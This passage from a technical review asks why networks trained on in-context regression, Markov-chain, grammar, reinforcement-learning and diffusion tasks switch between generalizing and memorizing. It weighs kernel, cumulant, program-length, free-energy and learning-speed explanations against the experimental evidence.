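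$$K(z,z') \approx \sum_{\ell} \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(z\cdot z')^{\ell}$$

The term with exponent ℓ contains products of ℓ numbers from the context. If the coefficients c_ℓ fall quickly enough, low-degree polynomials have the largest eigenvalues, and the kernel learns them first. Turnbull and Simon have not proved this ordering in general, but their predicted eigenvalues agreed well with numerical calculations for four common kernels.

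The target is dMMSE, because all the training contexts come from the task pool. Reversing the sign of every number in a context also reverses the sign of dMMSE's prediction, so dMMSE has no components of even degree. The kernel therefore learns the components of degree one, then three, then five, and so on.

### Why the degree-three part is nearly ridge regression

The degree-one part multiplies the new input by the average training task. This average is close to zero for a large random pool of tasks, so this part helps little.

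At degree three, the kernel can use the products y_j x_j from the earlier pairs. If the inputs are standard normal, the average of y_j x_j is the task vector w itself, so k pairs give the estimate

$$\hat{w} = \frac{c}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j x_j$$

where c is a constant. This works for any w, whether or not it is in the pool. Ridge regression starts from the same sum and then corrects for chance correlations among the inputs, which matter less as k grows.

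A component's weight depends on its average product with the target over the training data. Since y_j x_j contributes one coordinate of w and the target y contributes another, their product averages over the pool to a second moment, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks. One other degree-three term, based on the sum of the squared targets, depends partly on the pool's skewness. It is small in large random pools and disappears if the pool is centered and contains the negative of every task.

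Higher-degree components contain more factors of y_j x_j, so they depend on higher moments of the pool. Turnbull and Simon subtract what the lower degrees already capture, which leaves cumulants. The third cumulant measures skewness, and the fourth, or kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The full third cumulant first enters at degree five and the full fourth at degree seven. Both are zero for a normal distribution. Replacing the pool in the dMMSE formula with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance.

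The earlier pool of two one-dimensional tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, shows how memorization enters. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, as for a standard normal distribution, but its fourth cumulant is −2. For this pool, dMMSE estimates the task as

$$\hat{w} = \tanh\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j x_j y_j\Big)$$

The series for tanh(s) begins s − s³/3. The cubic term contains three factors of x_j y_j, so multiplying it by the new input gives a polynomial of degree seven. The kernel's best low-degree fit lacks the higher powers of s, although it is not simply the start of this series. Only those higher powers bend the estimate toward 1 or −1, the two stored tasks.

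The degree-three part only approximates ridge regression. Without noise, it recovers on average k/(k + d + 1) of the true task, or 64% with 16 pairs and eight dimensions. A degree-five term, also part of ridge regression, adds another 21 percentage points. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that when the pool has little skewness, networks able to learn features often acquire this term earlier than a kernel would.

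### Learning curves without learned features

Turnbull and Simon first trained kernels on 16 five-dimensional tasks. The measured errors matched the theory for up to 50,000 contexts. Over that range, the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression. The theory predicts that the error rises again with far more data, but exact kernel regression becomes computationally impractical before then. The setup was also favorable because the kernel left out the irrelevant even-degree terms and the experimenters adjusted the inputs so that ridge regression was exactly a degree-three polynomial.

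The experiments reached the memorizing phase with random-feature networks, which have two layers and keep the first fixed at its random starting values. These networks approximate a kernel but can train on a stream of new data. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks dropped below that of dMMSE between about 100,000 and one million contexts, as the network learned the degree-three part. After about ten million contexts, it began to learn the degree-five part and the error rose again. Transient generalization therefore does not require a network to form new features or circuits.

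Another experiment used only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network began to generalize after about one million contexts and eventually did so almost perfectly. It showed no sign of memorizing the four tasks by the end of training, at nearly 10⁹ contexts.

A trade-off based on program length would fail badly here. Each context contained 96 examples, so ridge regression was very accurate, and its loss was only about 0.016 nats per context higher than dMMSE's. A table of four tasks takes just 384 bits, or 266 nats, so an ideal Bayesian learner with that penalty would switch after about 17,000 contexts. This was a single run, and a network with 65,536 fixed features may be unable to represent dMMSE accurately, but the length of the table clearly does not explain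 why this network had not switched by then.

### Transformers and the shape of the task pool

The same theory suggests an experiment on transformers in which the task pool changes shape but not size. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 eight-dimensional tasks for 300,000 steps, or about 19 million sequences. Every pool had exactly zero mean and identity covariance.

One pool consisted of random normal vectors, adjusted to meet these conditions. The other two were symmetric, each made of 128 vectors and their negatives, so the third cumulant and all other odd ones were zero. The experimenters then optimized the vectors to reduce or remove the fourth cumulant. The table gives the size of each cumulant as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

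| Pool | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Separate numbers to store | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 2,048 | Earliest |
| Symmetric, reduced kurtosis | 0 | 2.4 | 1,024 | Later |
| Symmetric, no kurtosis | 0 | At most 0.002 | 1,024 | None during the run |

All three networks first approached ridge regression, then memorized in the order the theory predicts. The random pool differs from the symmetric pools in skewness as well as kurtosis. Comparing the two symmetric pools is cleaner, although the optimization also pushed the sixth cumulant toward zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the higher-order shape of the pool matters, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the fourth cumulant.

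Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. This suggests another explanation for the task diversity threshold, since the higher cumulants of a random pool shrink as D grows. But the number of tasks still limits how Gaussian a pool can be. With no more tasks than dimensions, a centered pool leaves some directions uncovered, and the network cannot learn to handle tasks in those directions. Larger pools are also limited. In eight dimensions, 128 free vectors have 1,024 adjustable numbers. Removing the fourth cumulant imposes 330 conditions on them, but removing the sixth would impose 1,716, which is generally impossible to satisfy with 1,024 numbers.

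### Can a trade-off account explain the delay?

Program length predicts that transformers will memorize a symmetric pool sooner than one without the symmetry, but they took longer. A program for a symmetric pool can store 128 vectors and generate the rest by changing signs, which halves the table from 65,536 bits to 32,768. With the earlier illustrative values (4,000 bits of code and β = 0.3), the penalty falls from 11.3 nats to 7.9. If the loss gap is the same and α = 0.5, the hierarchical model of Wurgaft and colleagues then predicts memorization in about half the time.

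A file compressor might miss the symmetry, but the model would then predict no difference. The model also doesn't explain why the two symmetric pools would differ from each other, since their tables are equally long.

The free-energy account has a similar problem if λ reflects how many numbers the network stores. That count is either the same for all three pools or lower for the symmetric ones. But the experiment did not estimate λ, so its true values could be in a different order.

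Both accounts could still hold if the loss gap were much smaller for the symmetric pools. That difference would have to come from dMMSE, because ridge regression has the same average error on all three pools. For given inputs, its expected squared error is a quadratic function of the task, so the average over a pool depends only on the pool's mean and covariance, which are identical in all three. Turnbull and Simon find only slight differences between the pools in dMMSE's error on new tasks, but the trade-off depends on its error on the training tasks.

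A rough calculation suggests that these errors differ too little to explain the delay. At this noise level, six examples almost always identify one of 256 well-separated tasks, whatever the shape of the pool, so dMMSE makes almost no avoidable error after that. Ridge regression's extra squared error over the last ten predictions in a sequence totals about 8, or 16 nats, and this part of the gap is nearly the same for every pool. Both predictors also give zero on the first prediction, so the pools can differ appreciably only on the five predictions in between. The total gap would have to be 30% smaller just to cancel the effect of the shorter table. That seems unlikely, but calculating dMMSE's training loss for each pool would settle the question.

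### Polynomial degree as a measure of complexity

A defender of the trade-off could reply that the experiment refutes it for only one measure of complexity. Polynomial degree is another, and kernel regression does weigh it against fit. With a suitable noise level, kernel regression's prediction is the average prediction of a Bayesian posterior whose prior makes components with small eigenvalues unlikely to be large.

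Suppose that a component of the target has size v and eigenvalue μ, and that the noise variance is s². If the components don't interfere with one another, giving this one the coefficient a after n examples costs

$$\frac{n(v-a)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{a^2}{2\mu}$$

The first term is the loss from fitting the component badly, and the second is the complexity penalty from the prior. The total is lowest when

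$$a = v\,\frac{\mu}{\mu+s^2/n}$$

The kernel has therefore learned half of the component when n = s²/μ. Turnbull and Simon use a fuller formula of the same form, in which the other components also affect the timing.

Gradient descent can follow the same order. In the linear attention model of Bai and Huang, eigenvalues control how fast each combination of weights approaches its final value. With added noise and weight decay, the distribution of the weights eventually becomes a Gaussian posterior centered on the solution gradient descent reaches without noise. For such models, the kernel account may provide the mechanism missing from the trade-off accounts.

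This measure of complexity also gives the right order for the transformers. If the loss gap is similar for all the pools, removing the fourth cumulant means more of the improvement must come from higher-degree components, which have smaller eigenvalues and therefore add more complexity. By this measure, dMMSE is more complex for the pool without kurtosis, even though its table is shorter.

However, the reply changes the trade-off considerably, because the kernel adds components one at a time rather than selecting between two complete strategies. The condition n = s²/μ also does not depend on the size v, so a component that would greatly reduce the loss does not appear any sooner. In the crossing argument, a larger loss gap makes the switch happen earlier. An experiment that varied the loss gap while keeping the eigenvalues nearly fixed could distinguish the two accounts.

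They agree more closely about the intermediate stage. Wurgaft and colleagues also call the generalizing solution "underfitting", and they attribute the underfitting to the complexity of the memorizing solution.

### How far the theory reaches

The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that other in-context tasks have a similar structure, but do not try to show this in general. Copying a label from the context, for example, may not be a low-degree part of the corresponding memorizing strategy. The theory's formulas for the learning curves also fail when the tasks have only one dimension.

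For transformers, the theory predicts the order of learning but not its timing. In a regression setting close to the one used for the transformers, Turnbull and Simon estimate that random-feature networks would need at least 100 times as much data to begin learning the degree-five part as to learn the degree-three part. The transformer with the random pool memorized far sooner than such networks would. Its ability to learn features must therefore strongly affect the timing, even if the switch doesn't require it.

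### Learning speed and shared circuits

Other explanations keep the competing strategies but do not weigh loss against complexity. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, treat memorizing and generalizing as largely independent circuits in a small transformer. Each circuit learns more slowly once the other has reduced the loss, so generalization appears if it forms before the network has memorized its list of tasks. In their model, it later fades only if regularization shrinks the attention weights once slow memorization has made them unnecessary. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* reports that circuits can also help each other. Its transformers first copied labels from the context and later relied on stored links between images and labels, but both strategies used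 nearly the same second layer. Networks trained on tasks that only copying could solve made little progress unless they received the second layer of a network that had ended up using the stored links. These accounts explain the path of training, including the effects of starting weights and shared parts, whereas a trade-off compares finished solutions and would favor the same one whichever circuit formed first. The two kinds of explanation can also apply to different parts of the same phenomenon. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses a race between circuits to explain the lowest task diversity at which generalization appears, but describes the later return to memorization as a form of overfitting.

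## Does the account hold beyond two strategies and toy tasks?

The trade-off formulas extend easily to more strategies, to language and to reward, and most results in these settings are in the direction the account predicts. But few of the experiments test the account, and the two clearest comparisons, on Markov chains and image generators, favor explanations based on learning speed.

### Four strategies for Markov chains

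With several candidates and fixed penalties, strategy i has a penalized loss of nL_i + K_i after n examples, where L_i is its average log loss and K_i its complexity penalty. The posterior favors the strategy with the lowest total, so some strategies may never lead. Suppose three strategies have losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 nats per example and penalties of 0, 300 and 500 nats. The second would overtake the first at 3,000 examples, but the third does so at about 1,667, so the second never leads. A trade-off account therefore predicts which strategies should appear and in what order.

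The Markov-chain setting of Park and colleagues has four candidate strategies, since a network can either memorize or generalize, and can do either by counting single states or transitions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* maps the order in which two-layer transformers adopt them. Every network first generalized from single-state counts. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized, identifying the chain from single-state counts at first and gradually shifting to transition counts. Networks trained on more chains switched abruptly to generalizing from transitions, and later memorized only if they had fewer than roughly 7,000 chains.

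The two transition strategies use different circuits, so in this case they are more than descriptions of behavior. To generalize, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them. To memorize, it averages information about neighboring pairs of states into a single vector that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

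The paper explains the boundaries by learning speed and capacity instead of fitting a trade-off model, and one of the stages would be hard to explain by program length. Both memorizing strategies need the same table of transition probabilities, so their programs differ little in length. The one that uses single-state counts needs an extra step to work out how often each chain visits each state, so its early appearance must have a cause other than a shorter program.

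In a more direct test, the researchers slowed the learning of one component that the generalizing circuit needs, without changing what the network could compute. The boundary at 94 chains rose by about a factor of two. A trade-off between loss and program length predicts no shift, because neither had changed for any strategy. A defender of the account could count the training method's biases as part of the prior, but the prior would then include learning speeds, which are supposed to be the rival explanation.

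### Four grammars for English sentences

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) calculated which grammar a Bayesian learner would prefer and compared it with what transformers learned. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". All the training sentences were consistent with both rules.

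The candidates were a context-free grammar that follows the hierarchical rule, a regular grammar that follows the linear rule, a flat grammar that lists every sentence type, and a one-state grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. A sentence type is a pattern such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The prior is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The table gives natural logarithms, and a higher total is better.

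| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The transformers trained on 120 types chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time on new sentence types. Those trained on 12 types chose it about half the time, which is consistent with the one-state grammar, since that grammar has no agreement rule. Varying the prior across 49 combinations of settings did not change the relevant rankings.

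This is a real test, because the transformers' behavior could have failed to match the calculation, but it covers only two data sets. The result also depends on how one counts evidence. Ahuja and colleagues count each sentence type once, although each network trained on 50,000 sentences. On the 120-type data, if all types are equally common, the flat grammar's loss is 0.54 nats per sentence lower than the context-free grammar's. Its prior disadvantage is 4,200 nats, so it would overtake the context-free grammar after about 7,800 sentences. If all 50,000 sentences counted fully, the Bayesian choice would therefore be the flat grammar, which amounts to memorizing the list of sentence types.

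The calculation doesn't explain the timing either. The transformers handled familiar sentence types perfectly long before they generalized hierarchically, and Ahuja and colleagues don't explain this delay. In a related task, turning statements into questions, they removed attention heads to look for smaller networks inside the full one. After about 9,000 steps, one subnetwork followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, while the full network followed it only 5% of the time. A subnetwork that followed the linear rule could still be found for most of the rest of training. The switch therefore changed which rule dominated, as in a weighted mixture, without erasing the old rule.

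### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues also estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights in two attention layers. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in the model's behavior and internal structure.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the previous one |
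| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common phrases and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Begins to form a circuit for copying repeated patterns, while λ falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Completes the circuit and improves at in-context learning |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage. The progression from simple statistics to copying is consistent with the account but doesn't test it, because nobody calculated when one strategy should overtake another. They also don't claim that λ causes the changes. The third stage is hard for the account to explain. If a later solution has a lower λ and no higher loss, the two-term formula favors it at every sample size, so the trade-off doesn't explain why it comes later.

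### From loss to reward

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, adapt the free-energy formula by replacing loss with regret, the expected reward a policy gives up compared with the best one. Following an idea from control theory, they treat e^(−cost) as a likelihood, which gives the posterior

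$$p(w\mid \text{data}) \propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

where G_n is the regret estimated from n episodes and φ is the prior. Episodes collected under an earlier policy count more if the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce them. The rest of the free-energy argument is unchanged, so a complex policy overtakes a simple one when n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in regret.

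The proof for the best policies requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent the best policy. Extending the proof to suboptimal policies, where the plateaus occur, requires a further condition that must be checked separately.

The experiment used a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The networks typically passed through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there, and finally went straight to the cheese. Each time the strategy changed, regret fell sharply and λ rose. Across 25 runs, the mean estimates of λ for the three stages were 28, 126 and 329.

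These results match a prediction that could have failed. But as in the toy network with pentagons and hexagons, λ could rise as training lowers regret without causing the changes. The formula also can't predict timing without an extra assumption, because rewards have no natural unit. Raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 10 would leave the best policy and every λ unchanged, but it would divide the critical value of n/log n by 10.

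The order of the stages doesn't depend on the unit. With the measured values of λ, the middle policy should lead at some point only if the first drop in regret is at least 48% as large as the second. Elliott and colleagues found that networks skipped the middle stage when slow routes reduced reward only slightly and the cheese was often away from the corner. Checking whether the ratio of the drops is below 48% in those cases would test the trade-off much better than checking whether regret and λ move together.

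### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, they receive noisy copies of real images and estimate the noise. For a fixed set of images, the best estimate follows the dMMSE formula with images in place of tasks, and a network that learned this estimate would only reproduce its training images. Each copy gets new noise, so the trade-off argument can apply even though the images repeat.

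In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images, D. The networks began to reproduce training images only after roughly 300 × D steps, or about 1.2 million steps for 4,096 images.

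A trade-off account can produce this linear delay. Suppose that storing each image costs c nats and that memorizing lowers the loss by ΔL per noisy image. At low noise the images are easy to tell apart, so ΔL should barely depend on D. With B noisy images per step, memorizing wins after

$$t^* = \frac{cD}{B\,\Delta L}$$

steps. If B is fixed, t* is proportional to D, as observed. But if every step uses the whole training set, B equals D and the delay should not depend on D at all. Bonnaire and colleagues ran this control, and the delay still grew in proportion to D.

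The account therefore fails if each noisy image counts as evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which counts steps, could still hold if batch size made no difference. With a constant loss gap, it makes the delay proportional to D^(β/(1−α)). This is linear in D only when β = 1 − α, so the formula could be fitted to a linear delay but does not predict one.

Bonnaire and colleagues instead attribute the delay to networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first. The memorizing solution has a smooth part, close to the generalizing solution, and an irregular part that depends on the particular training images. In a simplified model with fixed random features, they showed that the time needed to learn the irregular part grows in proportion to D. Their explanation resembles Turnbull and Simon's for regression, in which the generalizing solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing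 one.

### Choosing a hypothesis within a prompt

A trained network can also choose between simple and complex explanations while it reads a prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on Markov chains and regression tasks. Each kind of task mixed a simple class with a complex class that could reproduce any pattern from the simple one. When a prompt came from the simple class, the transformers favored the simple explanation. GPT-4 showed a similar preference on Boolean functions (rules with true-or-false inputs and outputs).

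The Occam factor explains this. A two-state chain that depends on the last two states has two more free probabilities than one that depends only on the last state. Under the BIC formula, these add a penalty of log n nats, which lowers the more complex chain's odds by a factor of 100 after 100 symbols, though the extra probabilities partly offset this by fitting noise. A network must make this adjustment to minimize its loss on the training mixture, so it would learn to do so even if training had no bias toward simple weights. The result is consistent with the trade-off account of strategy switches but does not test it.

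The same applies to evidence against Bayesian reasoning within a prompt. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer, which let them calculate exactly what a Bayesian learner with a prior for short programs would predict after each example. Language models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, while the Bayesian learner lost one for every nine and always recovered.

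The models had no information about which computer or prior the benchmark used, so Ozelim and Zenil warn against treating every difference as irrational. They also derive a limit that holds for other priors. A Bayesian mixture of deterministic programs that gives the true program a prior probability of p can lose at most −log₂ p bits in total. In 86.7% of 23,998 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits. A Bayesian mixture could lose that much only if it gave the true program a prior probability of less than 1 in 1,000. Still, a network could reason badly within prompts even if its training followed a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and the reverse is also possible.

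The two kinds of selection are connected, because moving from ridge regression to dMMSE changes the prior over tasks that the network in effect uses in every prompt. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) estimates this prior by letting a network generate long sequences and working out which task each one implies. This can reveal differences that comparing point predictions would miss, since two different posteriors over tasks can have the same average. With this method, both the task diversity threshold and transient generalization still appeared in urn, regression and Markov chain tasks. These results are stronger evidence that the switch happens, but they don't establish its cause.
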